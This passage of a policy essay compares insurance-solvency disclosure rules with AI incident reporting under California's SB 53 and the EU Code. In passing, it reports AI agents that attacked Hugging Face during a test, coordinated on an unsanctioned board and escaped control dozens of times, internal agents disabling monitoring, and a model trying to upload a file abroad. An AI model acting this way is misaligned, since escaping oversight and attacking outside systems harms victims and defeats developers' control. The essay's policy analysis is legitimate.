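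Outside evaluators also remove things from their reports. METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Sato, in reply to a question online, listed what METR had redacted from it: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had shared with OpenAI. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. But readers may find a conclusion harder to check without the longer extracts.

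Most of these examples come from Anthropic, partly because it marks its redactions. The examples don't show that it withholds more than other developers. A company that publishes a much shorter report with no redactions may be withholding far more.

Many gaps in AI reports are unmarked in this way. McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers frequently leave out basic details of their methods. Some reports claim that a model scored above the human average without making clear how expert the humans were. When OpenAI tested its o3 model, it replaced the multiple-choice format of a published laboratory test with open-ended questions. Such a change can improve a test, but outsiders can follow it only if the developer documents it well. Safety concerns seem unlikely to justify omissions like these. With a standard list of items, such as the one McCaslin and colleagues propose, readers can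 see which items a report has skipped.

### Danger or embarrassment

A developer could hide a failure by claiming that publishing it would be unsafe. It is embarrassing to admit that a filter failed, and details of how it failed may be dangerous to publish. Both often appear in the same paragraph, so the developer can cite the dangerous details as a reason to remove all of it. Outsiders who see only the published version can do little to guard against this. rud.is praised Anthropic's candour about its monitoring, "provided they aren't covering anything else up".

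One way to separate the two is to ask whether a vaguer version would still be dangerous. "A filter failed for three weeks" is usually safe to publish, even if the details are not. Whether the developer has fixed the problem also matters, because a flaw in a safeguard is much less useful to an attacker after the fix.

A developer can describe a serious failure without giving dangerous details, as Anthropic did in its August report. The disclosure fits both tests. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Publishing this while the gap was open would have shown attackers a way to get that help. By August the company had closed the gap, and it published the figures despite the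 embarrassment.

Unlike insurers under Article 299, developers under SB 53 have no duty to tell anyone when the reason for a redaction no longer applies. If a developer redacts a weakness in January and fixes it in March, the passage can stay redacted, even after the five years are up.

Defenders of redaction can reply that readers need not trust the developer's stated reason for a redaction, because a regulator or an outside reviewer can compare it with the redacted passage. This is a good reply where someone makes that comparison. The EU's AI Office can make it because it has the full Model Report. METR examined the scope of the redactions in the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and whether it agreed with the stated reasons, as it explains in *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026).

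Anthropic's policy requires such a check in only two situations. One is when its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests a review. The other is when a model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and a report covering it is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the redactions are significant. Staff who have read the full report can object.

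The biological filters were off for contractors at the time of Anthropic's February report, but nobody could have learned this by checking the report's redactions. The company has since admitted that the report did not consider the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, so it had no passage about them to redact.

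## When bad news must be published

A European insurer that runs short of capital must publish that fact, sometimes within weeks. It must also publish any increase its supervisor has made to its capital requirement because the normal calculation gave too low a figure. Frontier developers must report their worst incidents too, but only to regulators. SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice both set deadlines for these reports, but neither sets one for telling the public.

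### When a supervisor can add to the capital requirement

Under Article 37 of the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009), a supervisor can impose a capital add-on only after reviewing the insurer, only in exceptional circumstances and with stated reasons. The directive originally allowed it in three situations:

- The insurer uses the standard formula, but its risks differ significantly from the formula's assumptions. Normally the supervisor must also conclude that making the insurer build an internal model would be inappropriate or has not worked.
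- The insurer uses an internal model that misses some measurable risks, and it has not fixed the model in time.
- The insurer's governance is so poor that it cannot properly identify, measure or report its risks, and other measures are unlikely to correct this soon enough.

Later amendments added a ground for insurers whose risks do not fit the interest-rate adjustments or temporary reliefs they use. Another ground will apply from January 2027 to an insurer that meets its SCR only because of a temporary relief and has not sent the supervisor the required plan or progress report.

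The coastal insurer from the earlier example might fall under the first ground if the standard formula treats the failures of its two reinsurers as nearly unrelated. The supervisor would then set the add-on so that the insurer could again survive a one-in-200-year loss. An add-on for poor governance has no such target and only has to be proportionate to the risks the failings create, which leaves more to the supervisor's judgement.

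The supervisor must review every add-on at least once a year and remove it when the insurer has remedied the problem. An insurer with unusual risks may keep its add-on for years because it has nothing to remedy. Since an add-on is not always a sign of bad management, readers need to know the reason for it as well as the amount.

### The same ratio with and without an explanation

Article 51 requires the insurer to show the add-on separately in its SFCR, with concise information about the supervisor's justification. Suppose an insurer has own funds of €115 million and an SCR of €100 million, a ratio of 115%. The supervisor decides that weak governance is hiding some of the insurer's risks and imposes an add-on of €20 million. This raises the SCR to €120 million and lowers the ratio to about 96%. The insurer is now €5 million short and in breach, though it has lost no money.

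| | Own funds | SCR as published | Ratio | What a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the add-on | €115m | €100m | 115% | The insurer meets its requirement |
| After, with only the total shown | €115m | €120m | 96% | It is short of capital |
| After, with the add-on shown separately | €115m | €100m + €20m | 96% | It is short because its supervisor thinks €100m is too little |

EU countries could at first let their insurers publish only the total. The directive originally allowed this until 31 October 2017 at the latest, and legislators later extended the limit to 31 December 2020 (European Union, 2017). The start of the regime had been delayed from November 2012 to January 2016, so countries still had about five years.

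An insurer using the option could hide the supervisor's opinion but not a breach, because it still had to publish its full SCR. Hiding the opinion mattered most for insurers with plenty of capital. If the insurer in the example had own funds of €300 million, its ratio would have dropped from 300% to 250%, and readers might have assumed that it had taken on more business.

The European Union's amended directive deletes the expired option and keeps the duty to show add-ons separately, but it puts this breakdown in the part of the SFCR for market professionals. A policyholder who reads only the five pages written for policyholders will see a ratio that includes the add-on, and the directive doesn't require the insurer to mention there that the supervisor imposed one.

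### Why supervisors rarely use add-ons

Capital add-ons are rare. In 2017, six national authorities imposed them on 23 insurers, according to EIOPA (2018). In 2018, eight authorities imposed them on 21 of the 2,819 insurers under Solvency II. By 2020 the number had fallen to nine insurers, six non-life and three life, in seven countries (Regulation Tomorrow's *EIOPA publishes a report on the use of capital add-ons* (2021)). Britain's departure from the EU may explain part of the fall. The current historical series in EIOPA's *Statistical update CAO* excludes British insurers, so it is better for comparing years. EIOPA's *Insurance statistics* has data for every year from 2017 to 2024.

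Add-ons can be large for the few insurers that have them. EIOPA (2021) reported that in 2020 add-ons made up less than 0.1% of all insurers' SCRs, but 25% of the SCRs of the insurers concerned. Individual add-ons ranged from 1% to 86% of the insurer's SCR. If the 25% is a share of SCRs that already include the add-ons, the add-ons raised these insurers' requirements by about a third overall.

EIOPA has suggested that supervisors avoid add-ons because of their "negative image" and because it takes so much judgement to decide whether to impose one and how large it should be. In its full report on 2017, EIOPA said that supervisors made limited use of add-ons even where they considered them needed, and also blamed the legal language of "exceptional" circumstances and "last resort".

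If stigma partly explains why add-ons are rare, compulsory publication could leave policyholders worse off. A supervisor might hold back an add-on to spare the insurer embarrassment, leaving the insurer with too little capital. But publication can't be the whole explanation, because add-ons were already rare when countries could still keep them out of the SFCR. Publication may also have a benefit that no statistic records, since an insurer that fears a published add-on may fix the problem before the supervisor imposes one.

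### Deadlines for publishing a breach

The SFCR must give the amount of any breach of the MCR during the year, however small, and of any significant breach of the SCR, even if the insurer has since recovered. It must also explain the cause, the consequences and what the insurer did about the breach. The articles on disclosure don't define "significant". In the example, the shortfall is €5 million out of €120 million, or about 4%, so the insurer could argue that this rule doesn't require it to report the shortfall.

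Some breaches cannot wait for the annual report. Article 54 sets these limits, all counted from the day someone observes the breach:

| Breach | Publish immediately if | Otherwise, publish if the breach still exists after |
|---|---|---|
| MCR | The supervisor has no realistic short-term financing plan within one month, or does not expect to get one | Three months |
| SCR, if significant | The supervisor has no realistic recovery plan within two months | Six months |

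Suppose an insurer with a calendar financial year finds a significant SCR breach on 10 February 2027. If the supervisor has not received a realistic recovery plan by 10 April, the insurer must publish the amount and cause of the breach at once. If the insurer has submitted a realistic plan but still falls short of the SCR on 10 August, it must publish then, and add what else it intends to do. If it recovers in July, it can generally wait for its next SFCR, due by 5 May 2028. The public would then learn about the breach almost 15 months after the insurer found it.

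The delay gives the insurer a chance to raise capital before its customers lose confidence. Anyone who bought a policy from it in March 2027 took on some of the risk without knowing it. They would have lost nothing in the end, but they might have chosen another insurer had they known.

The limits in the table are minimum requirements. Article 54 requires an insurer to publish any major development that significantly affects the relevance of its last report, so it might have to disclose a very large breach sooner. Insurers with listed shares may also have to tell investors earlier under securities law.

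### When the insurer says there is no breach

Deadlines that run from the discovery of a breach do not help if the insurer denies the breach. Euroins Romania was one of the country's largest sellers of compulsory motor insurance. In March 2023 the Romanian financial supervisor withdrew its licence after concluding that it had far less capital than it needed. Eurohold, its Bulgarian parent group, rejected that conclusion. The two sides disagreed about, among other things, how far the insurer could rely on its reinsurance.

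Such a disagreement can produce two very different ratios from the same accounts. Suppose the assets of the insurer with own funds of €115 million and an SCR of €100 million include €60 million that it expects from a reinsurer. If the supervisor decides that the reinsurance contract does not really transfer the risk, it may refuse to count that money. Own funds then fall to €55 million and the ratio from 115% to 55%, even before any change in the SCR. Until that decision, the insurer would see no breach and would publish 115%.

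Customers who read only the insurer's own figure would get no warning. From 2027, most insurers will need a balance sheet audit, which should catch some such errors, but an auditor may also accept a contract that a supervisor later rejects. Publication is a much better safeguard when someone other than the firm can correct the figure before it is published.

### Market discipline or panic

Banks are the clearest example of why regulators might want to keep bad news quiet for a while. Suppose a bank owes €1 million to each of 100 depositors. Its loans will bring in €110 million if it waits for borrowers to repay, but only €80 million if it has to sell them this week. If the depositors wait, the bank can pay everyone. If they all demand their money this week, it can pay 80 of them and the other 20 get nothing. A depositor who thinks the bank is sound should still withdraw if she expects the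 others to, and bad news made public gives her a reason to expect that they will.

Goldstein and Sapra count this kind of overreaction among the drawbacks of publishing bank stress tests. Publication can also stop banks from helping each other. Two banks that don't know which of them will run short may agree to share the risk, but once the results show which one is weak, the other has little reason to agree. Banks may also make worse decisions to look better in the test. Goldstein and Sapra still favour publication on balance, because it strengthens market discipline.

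Insurers have less to fear from a run, because many of their customers have nothing they can withdraw. Life insurers that sell savings policies are more exposed, although Hanika found only uncertain evidence in German data that customers cash in these policies when a weak insurer's ratio falls.

The evidence on how publication affects supervisors also comes from banks. In 1989 the US Congress made bank regulators publish their formal enforcement orders, which tell a bank to correct specific problems, such as too little capital. Like a published add-on, a published order reveals that the supervisor has found something wrong. Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), in *Observing Enforcement*, found that once regulators had to publish their orders, they issued more of them, and issued them earlier, than before.

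The American result is the opposite of what one would expect from EIOPA's explanation for the scarcity of add-ons. It deserves more weight, since EIOPA was only suggesting why the numbers were low and had no earlier period of secrecy to compare them with. The American comparison is imperfect too, because the law changed in the middle of the savings and loan crisis, when many lenders were failing and regulators had other reasons to act. But Kleymenova and Tomy found similar results among the banks and regions that the crisis affected least, which makes the crisis a less likely explanation. European add-ons may also be scarce because the law requires supervisors to treat them as a last resort, whether or not they are published.

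The orders also became more complex and contained more standard wording, so the public received more documents but perhaps learned less from each. Regulators relied more on public signals, which makes a decision easier to defend but may lead a regulator to neglect what it has learned in private.

Deposits above the insured limit of $100,000 at the time fell at banks that received orders, especially when the news media covered the orders. Banks also failed sooner under the new rules, although capital ratios and asset quality improved. Whether earlier failure is bad depends on the bank. If a bank that cannot recover is losing $2 million a month, closing it six months earlier saves $12 million. But if withdrawals destroy a bank that would have recovered, publication caused the loss.

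### Which AI incidents developers must report

California's SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Only four kinds of event count:

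- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

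If a thief copied the weights of the most capable model in the world, the developer would therefore not have to report it as a theft unless someone got hurt. The law's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition, which also covers theft that leads to property damage. An employee may therefore be protected for reporting an incident that the company has no duty to report.

Developers that sign the EU Code report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. Their deadlines depend on the harm:

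| Event | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident |
| A death | 10 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days, if it is a critical safety incident |
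| Imminent risk of death or serious injury from an incident | No separate deadline | 24 hours, if it is a critical safety incident |

The EU deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. A cyberattack has a shorter deadline than a death, probably because an attack can still spread, so a few days may determine how much damage it does.

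Under the EU Code, after its first report, the developer must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report with an analysis of the root cause within 60 days of resolving it. In California, a developer that learns more after its first report may amend the report but doesn't have to.

The public gets very little from either system. From 2027, California's Legislature and Governor will receive yearly totals, but these are anonymised, so customers will not be able to use them to work out which developer to avoid. In insurance, EIOPA also counts add-ons each year, but each insurer must also publish its add-on under its own name.

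Even the totals could become incomplete, because the yearly summary covers only incidents that California's office has reviewed. SB 53 allows the office to accept compliance with a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict, and the federal rule need not require any report to California.

### The Hugging Face attack

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a group of its own agents had probably carried it out during a cybersecurity test (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). The public therefore heard about the attack from the victim, four days before the developer knew of its agents' probable role. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, 37 days after linking the attack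 to its agents.

It isn't clear that SB 53 required OpenAI to report this. If nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, only the provision on deceiving the developer could apply. METR found that the agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. That could count as getting around OpenAI's controls, but the provision applies only if there was also deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI could not easily have relied on the exception for tests, because a test of hacking ability is not designed to make a model deceive its developer. If the incident qualified, the 15 days to report it ran out on 4 August.

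The EU Code is much clearer about attacks of this kind. It lists cyberattacks as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so a signatory that traced one to its model on 20 July would have to report it by 25 July. A report under either deadline would not have informed Hugging Face's users, who learned of the attack because the victim chose to publish.

### The Medicare portal

In August 2026 an AI developer learned of access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later, depending on when in August it found out.

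If this was a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code, a report sent to the AI Office on 10 September would have been late whichever of those dates applied. A report sent that day would have met California's 15-day deadline if the developer found out on or after 26 August. However, the access might not count as a critical safety incident in California, because access to a health portal does not by itself injure anyone.

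A developer could also have met every deadline in both systems without telling Australia. SB 53 lets California's office share incident reports with other American authorities but doesn't mention foreign governments. The EU Code names the AI Office and national authorities, which in practice means European ones. The 24-hour rule might require a report to an Australian authority, but only for an imminent danger to life or health. For incidents like this, a duty to tell the organisation whose system the model entered would be more useful than a faster report to California, because that organisation can fix the vulnerability and warn its users.

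Publication would be a crude substitute for that duty. It would inform the Australian government, but also anyone who wanted to try the same route into the portal before the government closed it.

### What a published add-on would be for AI

A published capital add-on combines a supervisor's finding that the firm has underestimated its risk, a measure that costs the firm money, and a short public reason. An AI incident report contains the developer's account of what went wrong and none of these three elements, and the regulator may never state its own view.

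The nearest AI equivalent would be a published condition on how a developer may use a model. Suppose a developer assumes in its report that monitoring covers all the work its AI agents do, but the regulator finds that it covers only 80%. The regulator could bar the model from unmonitored work and publish two sentences giving the condition and the reason. The public would not need to know which 20% was unmonitored. As with an add-on, the regulator would review the condition every year and lift it once the developer had fixed the problem.

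A numerical version is possible but weaker. Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model scores 70 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the model scores 62. The regulator thinks the testers did not bring out the model's full ability and adds 10 points. This raises the score to 72, so the developer must add the safeguards, much as the insurer in the earlier example fell from 115% to 96% without losing any money. But an insurer's add-on usually has a target, the one-in-200-year loss, and a test score has no such target. The 10 points would therefore be little more than the regulator's hunch, and the published reason for adding them would be more useful than the number.

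California could not use either version today, because SB 53 gives its office no power to impose conditions. The EU is closer, because Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. The Code's rule on public summaries covers the developer's own documents, not such requests.

Publication might make a timid regulator more active, as it seems to have done with American bank regulators, or it might make the regulator hesitate, as EIOPA suspects. A law could reduce this hesitation by not describing the power as a last resort. It could also require the regulator to give reasons when it rejects a condition its own staff recommended.

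### Could there be a run on an AI developer?

Bad news can hurt an AI developer, because customers may cancel, investors may refuse to provide more money and employees may leave. But a bank run hurts the people supervision is meant to protect as well as the bank, because the last depositors in the queue lose their savings. When customers leave an AI developer, people outside the company are generally no less safe, and they may be safer if fewer people use a faulty model.

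There are exceptions. A developer that suddenly loses half its revenue might cut its safety staff first. A hospital that depends on a model could suffer if the developer collapsed or withdrew the model overnight. These risks are reasons to plan for an orderly exit, for example by giving essential customers time to switch, but they are fairly weak reasons to keep an incident secret, since the same collapse could follow from any other business failure.

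A closer equivalent to a bank run would be a rush of attackers to the model. If a developer announces that a safeguard has failed before fixing it, anyone who wants to misuse the model has a reason to act before the fix. In both cases, the announcement itself brings on the harm. This danger justifies delaying publication until the developer has fixed the safeguard or switched the model off, but it does not justify permanent secrecy.

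Article 54 already works roughly like this for insurers. An AI version could require a developer to tell the regulator and any victim within a few days, then allow it, say, two months to produce a realistic plan and six months to fix the problem. A developer that missed either deadline would have to publish the failure. Its next annual report would have to list, under the company's own name, every serious incident, including those it had since fixed.

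The part of Article 54 on publishing exact shortfalls would not transfer safely to frontier AI. An insurer still short of capital after six months can publish the exact figure because outsiders cannot exploit it as an attacker can exploit a broken safeguard. An AI developer with an unfixed weakness should describe it only in general terms. Even a general description could attract attackers, so the regulator would have to restrict the model before the announcement. If it could not, it would have to choose between leaving the public uninformed and telling attackers about a weakness that is still unfixed.

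## Public scrutiny where regulators are thinly staffed

A confidential risk report is useful only to the extent that its recipient can act on it. Suppose a developer tells California's emergency office that a model it uses internally sometimes disables monitoring. If nobody there can tell a minor fault from a serious danger, even a candid report achieves very little. One response is to publish the report so that researchers, journalists and campaigners can do the work the regulator can't.

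Public scrutiny can help when a regulator lacks time or skill, because outsiders can contribute both, but they cannot give it legal powers.

### Staff, skills and powers

Article 27 of Solvency II requires EU countries to give their insurance supervisors the means and expertise to protect policyholders. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, has well over 2,000 employees, although many of them oversee banks and securities markets. A supervisor with actuaries can rework the calculations in an ORSA report and can impose a capital add-on if it finds the insurer has understated its risks.

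The EU's AI Office is much smaller. In 2025 the European Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, and AI safety was only one of its units. But it also oversees far fewer firms. If it had 30 safety specialists and ten developers to oversee, each developer would have three full-time readers, more than most insurers can get. Finding people with the right skills is probably harder than finding enough people, because anyone who can tell whether a test brought out a model's full ability could also work for a developer.

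Since August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

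California's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. Under SB 53, it also receives summaries of AI risk, but the law appropriates no money for this work and doesn't require the office to hire AI specialists. It also gives the office no express power to reject a developer's assessment. The Attorney General has to sue to obtain penalties. Cities can't make up for a weak state office because SB 53 overrides any local rules adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

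| Authority | Staff and money | Can it get more information? | What can it do to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance supervisors | Countries must provide enough means and expertise | Yes, including papers prepared for the board | Impose a capital add-on; withdraw the licence |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all units | Yes, and it can test the model | Restrict or withdraw the model; impose fines |
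| California's Office of Emergency Services | No appropriation in SB 53 | No routine procedure | Nothing directly |
| California's Attorney General | A state law office that is adding AI expertise | Yes, by subpoena | Sue, for up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 |

California's emergency office therefore has two separate problems. Publication might help with one of them, its lack of specialists, provided that outsiders can judge and believe what developers publish and have some leverage over the developers.

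### A late model card

People need little skill to notice that a document is missing. In March 2025 Google opened its Gemini 2.5 Pro model to the public as an experimental release, without a model card, Google's name for a system card. At a summit in Seoul the year before, it had joined other developers in promising to be open about how they manage their models' risks. Google published a short card about three weeks after the release, and critics complained that it contained too little. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused the company of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

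The criticism may have led Google to publish the card sooner, or the company may have published it when it had always meant to. Because the promise was voluntary, critics could put pressure on Google only by embarrassing it.

SB 53 would make a similar delay riskier today. Transparency reports are due by the day of deployment, so anyone could notice one that was three weeks late. A developer might argue that an experimental release isn't deployment, since SB 53's definition excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. That argument would be hard to defend if the general public could use the model.

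### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Outsiders can also compare a developer's conduct with its published commitments. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated its cybersecurity risk "high" under its own Preparedness Framework, a rating it had given no earlier model. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53, which obliges large developers to follow their own frameworks (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The group said the framework required special safeguards at this level against a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities, and it saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place.

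OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently for extended periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and did not think they were ambiguous.

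Anyone can form a view on what the framework required, because both documents are public. Outsiders will find it much harder to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That is a good reason for doubt, but the group could not prove its case without better tests or access to the company's evidence.

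No penalty is known to have followed. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, critics again questioned whether the company had followed its framework. Fortune (2026) returned to the February dispute, in which neither side had changed its position.

Outsiders could not have made the complaint if only the regulator had received the framework. But the complaint shows how little they can achieve when the developer writes the standard. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as a low floor because a company can choose its own safety plan and change it as needed, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

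Critics can at least compare the plan with the law. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, written before SB 53 passed, defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. SB 53's thresholds, 50 people and $1 billion, are far lower. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many lesser harms, so the gap doesn't prove that it ignores them. Still, a reader can easily find the gap and ask what the company does about a catastrophe that kills 500 people.

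### What a subpoena produced

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General, 2026) also invited anyone with information about this or similar incidents to come forward, evidently because his office thought outsiders might know something useful.

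Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of stonewalling the state's investigations and endangering computer systems, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI gave it only a little public information, some "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. OpenAI had also told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Bonta alleges that it has not answered detailed questions about these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these cases are self-reported and are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

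OpenAI disputes this account. It told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports and would continue to share information with the Attorney General's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

If the state is right, seven weeks after the subpoena an authority with legal powers knew little more than an attentive member of the public. This supports compulsory publication, which would at least have guaranteed both a minimum of information. But it is also a reason not to expect too much from publication. A developer that resists a subpoena is unlikely to volunteer the same material to its critics, whereas the Attorney General can ask a court to intervene.

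The case also bears on whether readers can believe a public report. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during its tests, while it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. If OpenAI's staff missed the signs, they could have written an honest but wrongly reassuring risk report in June. The same report would have been dishonest if they ignored the signs, and readers could not have told the difference. OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

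Bonta is suing under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition claim covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court also counted misleading statements. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from misconduct, which would probably matter more than the penalties to a company of its size.

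### Substitution and support

Publication can make up for a weak regulator by letting outsiders find problems. They can press the developer directly to fix a problem, as they did with Google's late model card, or alert an authority that can act.

The investigation into Grok, xAI's model, is an example of outsiders supporting a regulator. In January 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an inquiry into reports that people were using Grok to make sexually explicit images of others without their consent. xAI said that month that it had introduced measures to refuse such requests. According to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian report based partly on a Reuters interview, Bonta was still seeking confirmation that any illegal conduct had stopped, and he said that stopping did not earn the company forgiveness.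 Outsiders could report the problem because the images were public. They could not have seen an unreleased model misbehave in a test, so for internal models they depend much more on what the developer publishes.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows when support is worth most. Suppose a risk report contains a serious flaw. The regulator notices it unaided with probability r. If the report is public, outsiders notice it with probability o and tell the regulator. Once the regulator knows, it gets the flaw fixed with probability a. If the regulator and the outsiders notice things independently, publication raises the chance of a fix by

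(1 − r) × o × a

Let o be 0.5:

| Regulator | r | a | Chance of a fix if confidential | Chance of a fix if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little skill, weak powers | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2% | 6% |
| Little skill, strong powers | 0.2 | 0.8 | 16% | 48% |
| Great skill, strong powers | 0.8 | 0.8 | 64% | 72% |

Publication adds most in the second row, where the regulator can act but often doesn't know that it should. In the first row, publication triples the chance of a fix, but 94% of flaws still go unfixed. The AI Office would be in the second row if it proved short of specialists. California's emergency office is closer to the first, unless the Attorney General acts on what outsiders find.

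The table doesn't account for public pressure substituting for action by the regulator. Suppose that when outsiders notice a flaw, public pressure has a 20% chance of making the developer fix it, whatever the regulator does. Publication then raises the chance of a fix from 6% to 15% in the first row, but only from 48% to 50% in the second. Public pressure helps most where the regulator is weakest, but even there most flaws remain unfixed.

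All these figures are too favourable if regulators and outsiders overlook the same things. They also depend on somebody passing the warning on and the regulator listening. The AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, and lets companies that build products on a model lodge complaints. California's emergency office also accepts incident reports from the public, but the law only permits it to review these, while requiring it to review reports from developers. Requiring at least a brief look at both would make more sense for an office that is short of time.

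### Why outsiders are a poor replacement

Outsiders watch some companies more closely than others. A campaign group has good reasons to concentrate on famous companies, and the cases above concern OpenAI, Google and xAI. OpenAI complains that California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Even if that is no defence, a less prominent developer with the same problem might escape notice. An insurance supervisor, by contrast, has to review every insurer, including those that get no press coverage.

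Some outside critics also have their own interests. In October Cohere, an AI developer, said that a model from its competitor Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test. Cohere may be right, but it would benefit if customers avoided Alibaba. Encode has a different stake in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute because it helped draft SB 53.

Small groups that criticize AI companies can face legal expenses. OpenAI sent Encode a subpoena that asked about its funders and any contact with Elon Musk. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Calvin thought OpenAI was using its lawsuit against Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied this and said the subpoenas were part of preserving evidence for the case. Whatever the motive, a small group has to spend time and money responding to a subpoena that a regulator could hand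 to government lawyers.

Developers may also react to scrutiny by publishing less. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's disclosures against it. In October the company had revealed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Public admissions should support an authority's case in this way. But lawyers at other developers will have noticed, and may advise their clients to admit less.

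Legislators could use publication as an excuse not to pay for a regulator, because publishing a report costs the state almost nothing, while specialists need salaries every year. If a legislature believed that the public would catch developers' mistakes, it might think an office of experts unnecessary, and then nobody would have the power to act on what the public found. SB 53 contains no appropriation, which is consistent with this worry but doesn't prove that anyone reasoned this way, since money for the office could still come through the state budget.

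In California, however, publicity about the summer's AI incidents seems to have increased the demand for regulation. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Governor Newsom signed an executive order that aims to speed up AI oversight and calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. He also signed two bills on safeguards for AI systems. But an attack on a well-known company attracts far more attention than a worrying paragraph in a risk report, so publishing such reports might not have the same effect.

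### When regulators become more capable

The case for publication weakens as regulators gain skill. In the table, raising r from 0.2 to 0.8 cuts the benefit of publication from 32 percentage points to 8. California's regulators may be gaining skill, since Mediafax reports that the Attorney General's office is strengthening its own expertise through a programme on AI oversight, accountability and regulation. If the AI Office could find nearly every flaw in a Model Report unaided, it would have less reason to publish the technical detail for outsiders to check.

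More legal power, by contrast, increases the benefit of publication, because a regulator that can act makes better use of what outsiders tell it. If the regulator in the first row of the table gained strong powers but no more skill, the benefit would rise from 4 points to 32. Giving California's office new powers would therefore not be a good reason to keep more reports confidential.

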